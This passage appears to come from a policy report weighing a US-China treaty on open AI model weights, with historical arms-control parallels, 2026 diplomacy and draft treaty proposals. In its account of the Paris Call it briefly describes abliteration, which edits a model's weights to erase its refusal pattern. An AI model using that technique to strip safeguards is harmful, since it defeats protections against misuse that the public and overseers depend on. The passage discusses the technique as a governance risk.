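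Both governments have a point, because distilling a model with permission is different from getting around a supplier's restrictions to do it. Distillation makes a treaty difficult because American officials would probably consider an agreement on weights worthless if Chinese companies could keep copying abilities through hosted access. Chinese officials, however, would probably see a ban on distillation as a way to make the American lead permanent.

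### The sanctions of October 2026

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies over the theft of AI trade secrets. The companies were connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer charged with the theft in 2024. According to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), they were Ding's start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology; an incubator that had invested in it; and three entities linked to the incubator. A jury convicted Ding in January of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal.

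The Department of Homeland Security revealed on the same day that it had ordered federal agencies to stop using DeepSeek. It issued the order in late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Three days before these announcements, the Chinese government had proposed its own export controls on AI.

China's commerce ministry objected to both American measures the next day and promised "all necessary measures". In the same statement, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), it also urged the United States to make good use of the two countries' new dialogue on AI. The presidents still met a month later, but the dispute makes a treaty harder to justify at home. American officials would be asking the Senate to trust a government they accuse of tolerating theft, and Chinese officials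 would be making concessions to a government that was punishing their companies.

### Who gives up an advantage first

American and Soviet diplomats failed to solve a similar problem in 1946, when the United States had about nine atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. On 14 June the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines, and license and inspect the rest. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

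Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. They would work out the controls separately, and the great powers would keep their vetoes.

Each plan required the other side to take the larger risk first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Even after the United States disposed of them, its scientists would have known how to make more. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs without any way to check whether Soviet scientists were building one.

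The commission endorsed the American approach on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Stalin might never have accepted any plan. Soviet scientists had started their first reactor five days before the vote, and they tested a bomb in August 1949.

Chinese officials would see a ban on publishing frontier weights much as Gromyko saw Baruch's plan, because Chinese companies would have to stop publishing the weights that win them users abroad, while American companies would keep the strongest models. The Chinese government would probably ask the United States to supply chips first, or to accept limits on closed models as well, and American officials would want to see Chinese restraint before offering either.

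The two governments could split the exchange into small steps. The United States might license a batch of chips for every three months in which no Chinese company published a model above an agreed level of ability. If the deal collapsed, Chinese companies could immediately publish everything they had withheld, but the United States could not get its chips back. The withheld models would have lost some commercial value by then but would be no less dangerous.

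### When cheating would pay

Even if the two governments agreed on the order of concessions, each would need to believe that the other had good reason to comply. A simple calculation illustrates what this requires, though the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a state gets 0 if it complies, gains g if it cheats undetected and loses L if it is caught. If the chance of detection is p, the expected value of cheating is

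(1 − p)g − pL.

This is negative, so that complying is better, when

p > g/(g + L).

If the gain from cheating undetected is three times the penalty for being caught, the chance of detection must exceed 75% to deter cheating. If the penalty is three times the gain, the chance need only exceed 25%. Heavy penalties can therefore partly make up for weak inspections. But if inspectors have only a 5% chance of finding a hidden copy, the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain.

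The formula holds only if a state loses its gain when caught, which is doubtful for weights. A government that hands over one forbidden copy may have another, and nobody can take back a model that has leaked onto the internet. If the state keeps its gain when caught, cheating is worth g − pL, and the condition becomes p > g/L.

| Gain (g) | Loss (L) | Detection needed if the cheat loses the gain | Detection needed if the cheat keeps it |
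|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | More than 75% | Even certain detection is not enough |
| 1 | 3 | More than 25% | More than 33% |
| 1 | 19 | More than 5% | More than 5.3% |

The gain from cheating also depends on how close the race is. If American and Chinese models were almost equal, a secret model a few months ahead might give one side a real military advantage. If one country were far ahead, it would gain less from cheating, but the other might gain a great deal by stealing the leader's weights. A research breakthrough could change the gap within a year of signing, so a penalty large enough to deter cheating at the start might become too small.

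The loss is just as uncertain, because punishing a large trading partner also hurts the country that does it. After the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. In September 2026 American officials were still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A Chinese leader might reasonably doubt that an American president would risk another such shortage over one undeclared model, and so discount the threatened penalty.

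The calculation also treats each country as a single decision-maker. But an intelligence agency might gain from a secret model while exporters lost business to sanctions, and a president might break a treaty to please voters or help domestic companies. But if a serious attack with an open-weight model frightened the public, a leader might comply even when cheating seemed advantageous.

### North Korea and the aftermath of a breach

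North Korea built nuclear weapons even though inspectors caught it breaking the rules early. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. They soon found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. When the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to see two suspicious sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty.

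Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice ran out. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

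The agency reported the breach to the UN Security Council in February 2003, but the council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. North Korea had carried out five more tests by 2017. The sanctions became severe, but North Korea kept its weapons, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored compliance.

The freeze delayed the programme, and other governments had more than a decade between the first evidence of cheating and the first test. With model weights there would be no such interval, because a state that left a treaty with a hidden copy could use it the same day. Negotiators could make a departing state answer for breaches it had committed as a member, but it would still have the copy.

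The Security Council would be even less useful against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here, because each can veto its decisions. Baruch had tried to remove this problem. Each country would have to rely on its own tariffs, sanctions and chip controls to punish the other, and both already use all of these without a treaty.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The presidents met three times between May and November. After the Beijing meeting in May, both governments expressed interest in "guardrails" for AI and agreed to further official talks. American media had reported beforehand that the agenda included the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups, though Loke and Casper note that nobody had officially confirmed this. That agenda item appears to be the closest any of the three meetings came to the subject of model weights.

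The Washington meeting in September produced more in writing. Earlier that week, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York for what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the Chinese government announced the same two things. Neither announcement mentioned weights or open models, or defined an incident.

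The White House said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua kept calling it artificial intelligence. Trump wrote on the morning of the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, standing beside him, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November lasted about an hour. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should start without them. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans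 in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

Trump said in Shenzhen that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). During the same visit, he opposed international AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on AI safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

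If someone stole or leaked a dangerous model, the first government to find out could use the incident channel to warn the other. The channel does not oblige either country to prevent a leak, and a promise about military decisions does not affect who may publish or hold a model.

### Keeping dangerous models from everyone else

Rivals have cooperated before to keep other countries from acquiring a weapon. In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both already had large arsenals, which the treaty let them keep. By then the American government had given up its plan for a jointly run NATO nuclear fleet, which the Soviet government had opposed because West Germany would have taken part.

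Loke and Casper see a similar opportunity for cooperation on open-weight models. Both governments want open models to flourish, and a disaster caused by an open model could turn the public in both countries against all of them. Both countries already look for dangers in these models. An American government centre has tested DeepSeek's, and a Chinese think tank with government links has tested 15 open models for writing software. Because anyone can download and examine published weights, neither side would have to trust the other's account of them. Loke and Casper suggest starting with a technical working group instead of a treaty.

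Model weights are easy to check once they are public, which helps in setting common standards. But to stop a dangerous release, the United States and China would have to test models beforehand, which again raises the problem of letting a rival inspect a company's secrets. Each government could test its own companies' models with the same methods and share only the results, if each were willing to believe what the other reported.

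It is also unclear how much danger Chinese officials see in open release. Webster suggests several reasons they have tolerated it so far. They are probably confident that surveillance and censorship would stop dissidents from using a model to organise a revolt. They already consider China very vulnerable to foreign hackers, so a better hacking model would only change a threat they already face. And since American developers usually reach new abilities first, Chinese officials may expect to see any disaster coming in time to block their own companies' next release.

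Another reason, an engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang, is that few people have the computing power to use the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, and the American government, which has enough, already has better models. This argument is more reassuring about large cyber campaigns than about biological weapons. Webster thinks a laboratory demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might change minds in Beijing, but officials could respond by requiring safer training data or stronger refusals instead of closing the weights.

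China would give up much more than the United States by agreeing to stop publishing the best weights, which further weakens the nuclear comparison. In 1967 neither superpower was gaining goodwill by giving other countries nuclear weapons. China has promoted open models to developing countries as a public good, and some of them would resent losing access. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The remark was probably aimed at American chip controls, but it would apply equally to a Chinese-American agreement on weights.

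Finally, the Chinese government does not need a treaty to stop its companies from releasing a model. Webster has no doubt that it could do so whenever it chose. If it feared a particular model, it would probably block its release anyway, and the United States would benefit without offering anything in return. A treaty would matter most in the narrower case where officials in both countries thought a model too dangerous to publish, but each feared that the other's companies would release an equivalent and take the users.

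## Where a treaty could be negotiated and how long it would take

Even if American and Chinese officials agreed that a model was too dangerous to publish, they would still need a forum to negotiate rules, and other governments would want a say. Several forums already discuss AI, but those that include both countries have produced only voluntary texts, and China has not signed the one convention that sets binding rules on AI.

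### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly set up its Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its scientific panel in August 2025. All 193 members may take part in the dialogue, and 163 countries sent delegations to the first session, in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The dialogue can't make binding rules. Its Geneva session produced a summary by the two chairs. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

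The United Nations lists developing "open artificial intelligence models" on the dialogue's agenda, so a government that proposed restricting weights there would be arguing against part of the mandate. It might also find little support. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

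The 40-member scientific panel cannot bind anyone either. Its chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. The panel could still help by settling some facts, such as how much danger a published model adds.

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to spend no more than a year developing a global framework, with independent oversight, for managing AI risks (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI systems.

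Guterres appears to have asked for something looser than a treaty on AI risks. In the Security Council speech reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked for a "framework" for those risks but a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons. In 2023 he had asked governments to conclude the weapons instrument by 2026, but in November 2026 he was still urging them to start negotiating. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will inherit the new deadline.

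The Security Council is the one UN body that can impose rules on countries that have not agreed to them. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. In April 2004, seven months after President George W. Bush proposed the idea, the Council ordered every country to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could order every country to stop private parties from publishing or hosting certain weights. But the 2004 resolution did not restrict the permanent members' own arsenals, whereas one on weights would apply directly to Chinese companies that publish them.

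### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified. By late October 2026, Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council members, and comes into force at least three months later. The EU is not a Council member, so it does not count towards the three. Even if four more governments had ratified that week, the convention could not have come into force before February 2027.

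The scope of the Council of Europe's AI convention is a poor fit for model weights. The convention requires governments to apply its rules to public authorities, but for private companies, each government can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures" (Council of Europe, 2024). Norway chose to apply the rules to companies, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act.

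The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI excludes defence altogether, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security exemption a blanket one and notes that it applies to any kind of organisation. A company training a model for an intelligence agency could therefore fall outside the rules.

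No article deals with weights or open models. Governments could add a protocol on them, since the preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues. But a protocol restricting weights would have to remove the exemptions, because it would need to cover unreleased models most of all. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only if invited, with every party's consent.

### Summits and the Paris Call

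The AI summits have been more successful at bringing the United States and China together. Both signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Z.ai, promised to invest in security for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The promise concerned theft, so a company could keep it and still publish the same weights later.

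The summits have no permanent staff or fixed membership, and each host shapes the agenda. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China endorsed a voluntary text with a mildly favourable sentence about open-source applications.

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a smaller meeting on 9 November 2026, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed these six plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also listed nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face.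 The Canadian version had included a tenth, the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, the companies behind the strongest open-weight models, also did not sign.

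Unlike most such texts, the Paris Call has a clause on open weights. In it, developers "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, including by abliteration, which means editing the weights to erase the internal pattern that makes a model refuse requests. They also acknowledge the importance of addressing this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development, but they don't commit to any specific action. Elsewhere they commit to mechanisms for shutting models down, but only for operations "within their control", which excludes every downloaded copy. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA criticized it as weak.

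### Vetoes, votes and clubs

Many UN and disarmament bodies work by consensus, so a text passes only if no government formally objects. If each government independently had a 99% chance of going along with a text, a group of nine would all agree 91% of the time, the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls 66% of the time, and all 193 UN members only 14% of the time. The true odds for a large group are probably better, because governments follow allies and dislike objecting alone. Drafters also improve the odds by removing whatever anyone might object to, which is one reason texts adopted by consensus tend to be vague.

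Negotiators got around a veto to adopt the treaty banning nuclear tests, but 30 years later it is still not in force. In August 1996 India blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus. Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it three weeks later by 158 votes to 3. However, the treaty comes into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. Nine ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States and China.

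Without such a clause, a majority of states can bring a treaty into force among themselves, as supporters of the 2017 nuclear weapons ban did without the nuclear powers. A majority of UN members could likewise ban the publication of dangerous weights, but the ban would not bind the United States or China unless they joined.

A small club including the United States and China could do more, but it would have trouble persuading everyone else to cooperate. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. Many of the 118 have since taken part in the Geneva dialogue or endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so the count is out of date, but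 it explains why they distrust rules that others write.

That distrust matters because any country left out could host the banned model weights. Participants at the Barbados summit asked for shared regional pools of AI chips and stronger safety institutions. A club that offered only restrictions would do little to meet that request.

Tanner and colleagues describe a July workshop where participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models. One participant thought the UN could best help by coordinating existing bodies instead of writing new rules. Starting with cooperation between the United States and China seems realistic, though countries in the General Assembly might then be voting on a text that those two governments had already settled.

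### Years of talks and months of lead

Arms control treaties usually take years. The table counts from the first formal negotiations, which for the Non-Proliferation Treaty means the first American draft.

| Agreement | Talks began | Opened for signature | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | About 4½ years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 17 years |
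| Nuclear test ban | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not yet | Nearly 33 years so far |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | About 2 years |
| Convention on notifying nuclear accidents | July 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | About 3 months |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | April 2022 | September 2024 | Not yet | Over 4½ years so far |

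Open-weight models trail closed ones by three to seven months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and about five months later the open-weight GLM-5.3 offered comparable abilities. If governments had begun negotiating a treaty that April, it would not come into force until spring 2028 at the pace of the Montreal Protocol, or late 2030 at the pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

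A treaty is therefore very unlikely to stop the model that led governments to negotiate it. Even a slowly negotiated treaty could still cover later, more dangerous models, but governments would have to start negotiating before they had seen those models.

The convention on nuclear accidents was much faster because the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 had frightened governments and the treaty required little of them. They promised to warn each other of accidents whose radiation might cross borders, and only three had to join for the convention to take effect. A treaty restricting model weights would require far more, so a similar shock might shorten the talks without reducing them to three months.

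### Can an annex keep up?

Negotiators might reach a treaty sooner if they agreed on a short framework first and settled the details later in annexes that are easier to change. The best example of this approach working is the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

The original protocol would have halved production of the main chemicals, called CFCs, by the end of the 1990s. Its parties can tighten limits on chemicals already covered without a new round of ratifications. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. Six months after formal notification, the decision binds every party, including those that voted against it.

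In June 1990, after the scientific evidence had become more alarming, the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. This change took effect in March 1991. In November 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries up from 2000 to 1996, and that change took effect in September 1993. The two changes took effect about eight and ten months after they were agreed, compared with the 27 months it took to add Novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

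Adding a new chemical to the protocol is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The first such amendment took just over two years to come into force. In a treaty on weights, lowering a threshold for training compute could be a quick adjustment, but extending the treaty to distilled models or hosted access would probably require an amendment.

Even eight months is longer than the current lag between closed and open models. Negotiators could avoid some of the delay by scheduling yearly reductions in the threshold in the original treaty, much as the Montreal Protocol set its first production cuts years in advance. They would have to guess how quickly training methods will improve, but they could correct the guess later through an adjustment.

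The harder part is getting governments to accept a vote that could bind them against their will. It helped ozone negotiators that a few companies made most of the CFCs and that the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. The parties also appear never to have needed the vote, since they have agreed on every adjustment by consensus. American and Chinese AI companies would have no comparable substitute to sell if a vote went against them.

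### Companies hold the weights and states sign the treaties

Governments owned the bombs that nuclear treaties limited, so they could carry out many of their promises by ordering their own armed forces to act. Private companies own most frontier weights, and a treaty does not normally bind a company directly, so each government that joined would have to pass laws binding its developers, its data centres, the sites that host models, and anyone else who keeps a copy. Companies can also sign declarations themselves, as they did in Paris, but courts cannot enforce those declarations.

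The Chemical Weapons Convention faced the same problem with chemical companies. It requires each member to write the treaty's prohibitions into its criminal law and apply them to its citizens abroad. Covering citizens abroad would matter even more for AI, because a small team with a copy of the weights can move to another country more easily than a chemical plant can.

Passing the national laws needed to carry out a treaty can take years. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but Congress did not pass the law to carry it out until October 1998, 18 months after the Senate approved the treaty. International inspectors first visited American chemical companies in 2000. China can move faster when its leaders want an agreement. It ratified the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization less than four months after signing, though that agreement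 required little of Chinese companies.

To ratify a treaty under the US Constitution, the president must send the text to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee normally considers it. Two-thirds of the senators present must then approve the treaty. If all 100 are present, approval takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. Neither party has held 67 seats since 1967, so a treaty would need support from both. The Senate can attach conditions to its approval, and the president can still decide not to ratify.

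A treaty on weights would then almost certainly need a law passed by both the Senate and the House of Representatives before it could bind companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty does not automatically become enforceable in American courts, even though it binds the country internationally. Congress would have to decide who needs a licence, which agency inspects developers, and what the penalties are. If Congress failed to act, the United States could be in breach of the treaty even if every American company obeyed domestic law.

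An international agreement can avoid the two-thirds vote if both houses of Congress approve it by simple majorities, as they did in 1972 for a temporary agreement with the Soviet Union limiting nuclear missiles. A president can also make some agreements alone, but a 1961 law forbids this for agreements that limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner". Whether model weights are armaments is unsettled. Even if they are not, an agreement made by the president alone would give the government no new power to stop a company from publishing them.

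Whichever route they chose, Congress and the president could not use a treaty to override constitutional rights, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). A developer could argue that a ban on publishing weights violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for weights because people cannot read them as they read source code, and the government could point to the danger of a particular model. But a lawsuit might take years, and a judge could suspend the ban in the meantime.

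## Draft treaties and narrower agreements

Governments have no negotiating text on model weights, but researchers have drafted several treaties on advanced AI that would affect weights. Most would limit how companies train models, but would do little once a company has published a model's weights. Narrower agreements would be easier to reach, though each leaves out something a full treaty would need.

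### Four written proposals

Most proposals apply only above some level of training compute, but that level varies widely. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found thresholds from 10²¹ operations, suggested by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, suggested by the campaign group PauseAI. Sixteen H100 chips running at full speed could perform 10²¹ operations in about 17 hours. A proposal from July 2026 goes as high as 10²⁷, a million times the lowest figure. The people who suggested the lowest thresholds want a wide margin of safety, while the person who suggested the highest wants rules that most countries would accept.

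The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the strictest. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for any other run above 10²². American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and agree in writing before training began. The developer would have to show its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council, and either could veto its decisions.

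Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using weights that are already public. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had published the weights of many of them. The agreement would instead ban retraining an older model with more than 10²³ operations. This would stop a company from making an old model much stronger, but it would not stop a criminal from removing safeguards. Fine-tuning a model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time on 10 million fragments of text takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 3,000 times fewer than the number that would require permission.

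*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same limits on training but is governed differently. A new agency would have a 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries, and most decisions would need only a majority. The council could call for sanctions or make a violator give up chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centres, including those of countries outside the treaty. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and first remove or disable its large groups of AI chips. This rule is a sensible response to North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with its equipment intact, although it would not reveal a hidden copy of a model.

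Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder treaty that would let developers continue unless auditors found an unacceptable risk. Government AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold and periodically test models above it during development. Accredited private firms would audit each developer's security and management. If the institutes were not satisfied, the developer's government would have to pause the work. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models.

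*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), written for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, proposes binding international rules only for loss of control over AI and for its misuse in biological, cyber or military attacks. The proposal is based on international banking rules. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and left other banks to national governments. The binding AI rules would apply to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and had abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on testing and decide everything else for themselves. Poorer countries would get help adapting open models, which development banks would fund as public goods.

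The comparison with banks works better for closed models than for open ones. A regulator can order a bank to hold more capital at any time, but nobody can impose a new condition on a model that people have already downloaded.

| Proposal | Trigger | Main duties | Who checks | Penalty | Models already released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²² operations | Get approval, stay below 10²⁴, and keep large groups of chips at monitored sites | American and Chinese inspectors and a technical body | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the work | People may use them but not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations |
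| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Training above 10²² operations | Report the run, stay below 10²⁴, and keep large groups of chips at monitored sites | A new international agency | Loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | The same limit on retraining, but no article on publishing weights |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A compute threshold set by safety institutes | Audits of models, security and management | Safety institutes and private auditors | A pause in development | No provision |
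| Stauffacher | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations plus exceptional abilities | Binding rules on extreme risks, still to be negotiated | No inspectors named, but a UN panel reviews the threshold | None named | No provision for recall, but public funding for open models |

### If a company publishes a covered model

The treaties could do more before a model is released than after it. If a company in a member country published a model that could help someone design a virus, thousands of people might download it within hours.

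Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would stop any training run that took more than 10²⁴ operations. They could also pause a smaller run if tests showed worrying abilities. But a company would not break the limits on training by publishing a model after an approved run, and this becomes more likely each year as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues argue for acting before anyone has trained such a model. Afterwards, they say, governments would also have to control how people run models, which would take more invasive measures than the agreement contains. If the company were American or Chinese, its own government could veto a joint response.

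*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would prevent any single government from vetoing a response to a violation, but the penalties it allows would not recover the weights. An air strike on a data centre would not destroy the copies on thousands of private drives. The treaty's agency could demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, but that would leave enough time to copy the weights elsewhere.

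The safety institutes in the treaty by Scholefield and colleagues would have a good chance of noticing the danger early, because they would test the model during development and could examine its inner workings. But a pause in development would not affect a finished model. Cloud companies would have to check their customers and report how much computing those customers use, which might expose someone running the model on a large scale but would not expose someone with 25 chips of their own.

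Stauffacher's rules might not cover the model. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so an open model could be very dangerous without being "well beyond the prior state of the art". Its training compute might also fall far below the threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that training two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

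A clause forbidding developers to publish a model's weights until an agreed body had tested the model would fill much of this gap. But negotiators would then have to settle whether governments should restrict publication, a dispute they can largely avoid by limiting only training.

A court order would not help for long either. In March 1979 the American government obtained one to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar information. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* points out that the Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether such secrecy violates free speech.

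A narrower agreement could make countries pay for damage caused by model weights their companies release. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches a space object is liable for any damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and received 3 million. A similar rule for weights would give governments a reason to check releases. But it would be harder to apply than the space rule, because Canada could identify the satellite, while the victims of a cyberattack might never find out which model the attacker used or whether another model would have worked just as well.

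### Objections to the drafts

Some of the main objections appear in the drafts themselves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse its power to centralise chips, monitor training and keep track of researchers. They reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. This reply is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but much weaker for someone who doubts it or worries mainly about cyberattacks with open weights, because governments would gain these powers to guard against a danger that might not exist.

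Some earlier proposals would have concentrated power further. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would let only a joint international laboratory train models using more than 10²³ operations, and would ban everyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵. Fewer places would hold the weights of the strongest models, but the countries that controlled the laboratory would have models nobody else was allowed to build. Scholefield and colleagues decided against any exemption for such a laboratory.

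The monitoring would also extend well beyond data centres. Under the treaty published with the book, the agency could interview AI researchers, monitor where they work and travel, and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues reply that the American government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research, and that narrow powers and openness about their use would reduce the risk of abuse. But nuclear secrecy affects a small field, while millions of people use and adapt AI models. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, one of the agreement's co-authors said that similar things have been done before "to some extent", but cautioned that this does not make the proposal normal.

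Both MIRI's agreement and the book's treaty would also restrict research, including work on more efficient training. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea" but think it is unavoidable. They use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in about two and a half years one chip could do the work of the 16 that the agreement leaves unmonitored, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes limits on large training runs as "a solid start" even without the research ban. The ban would especially affect open models, because the book's treaty restricts research on training methods designed for consumer hardware.

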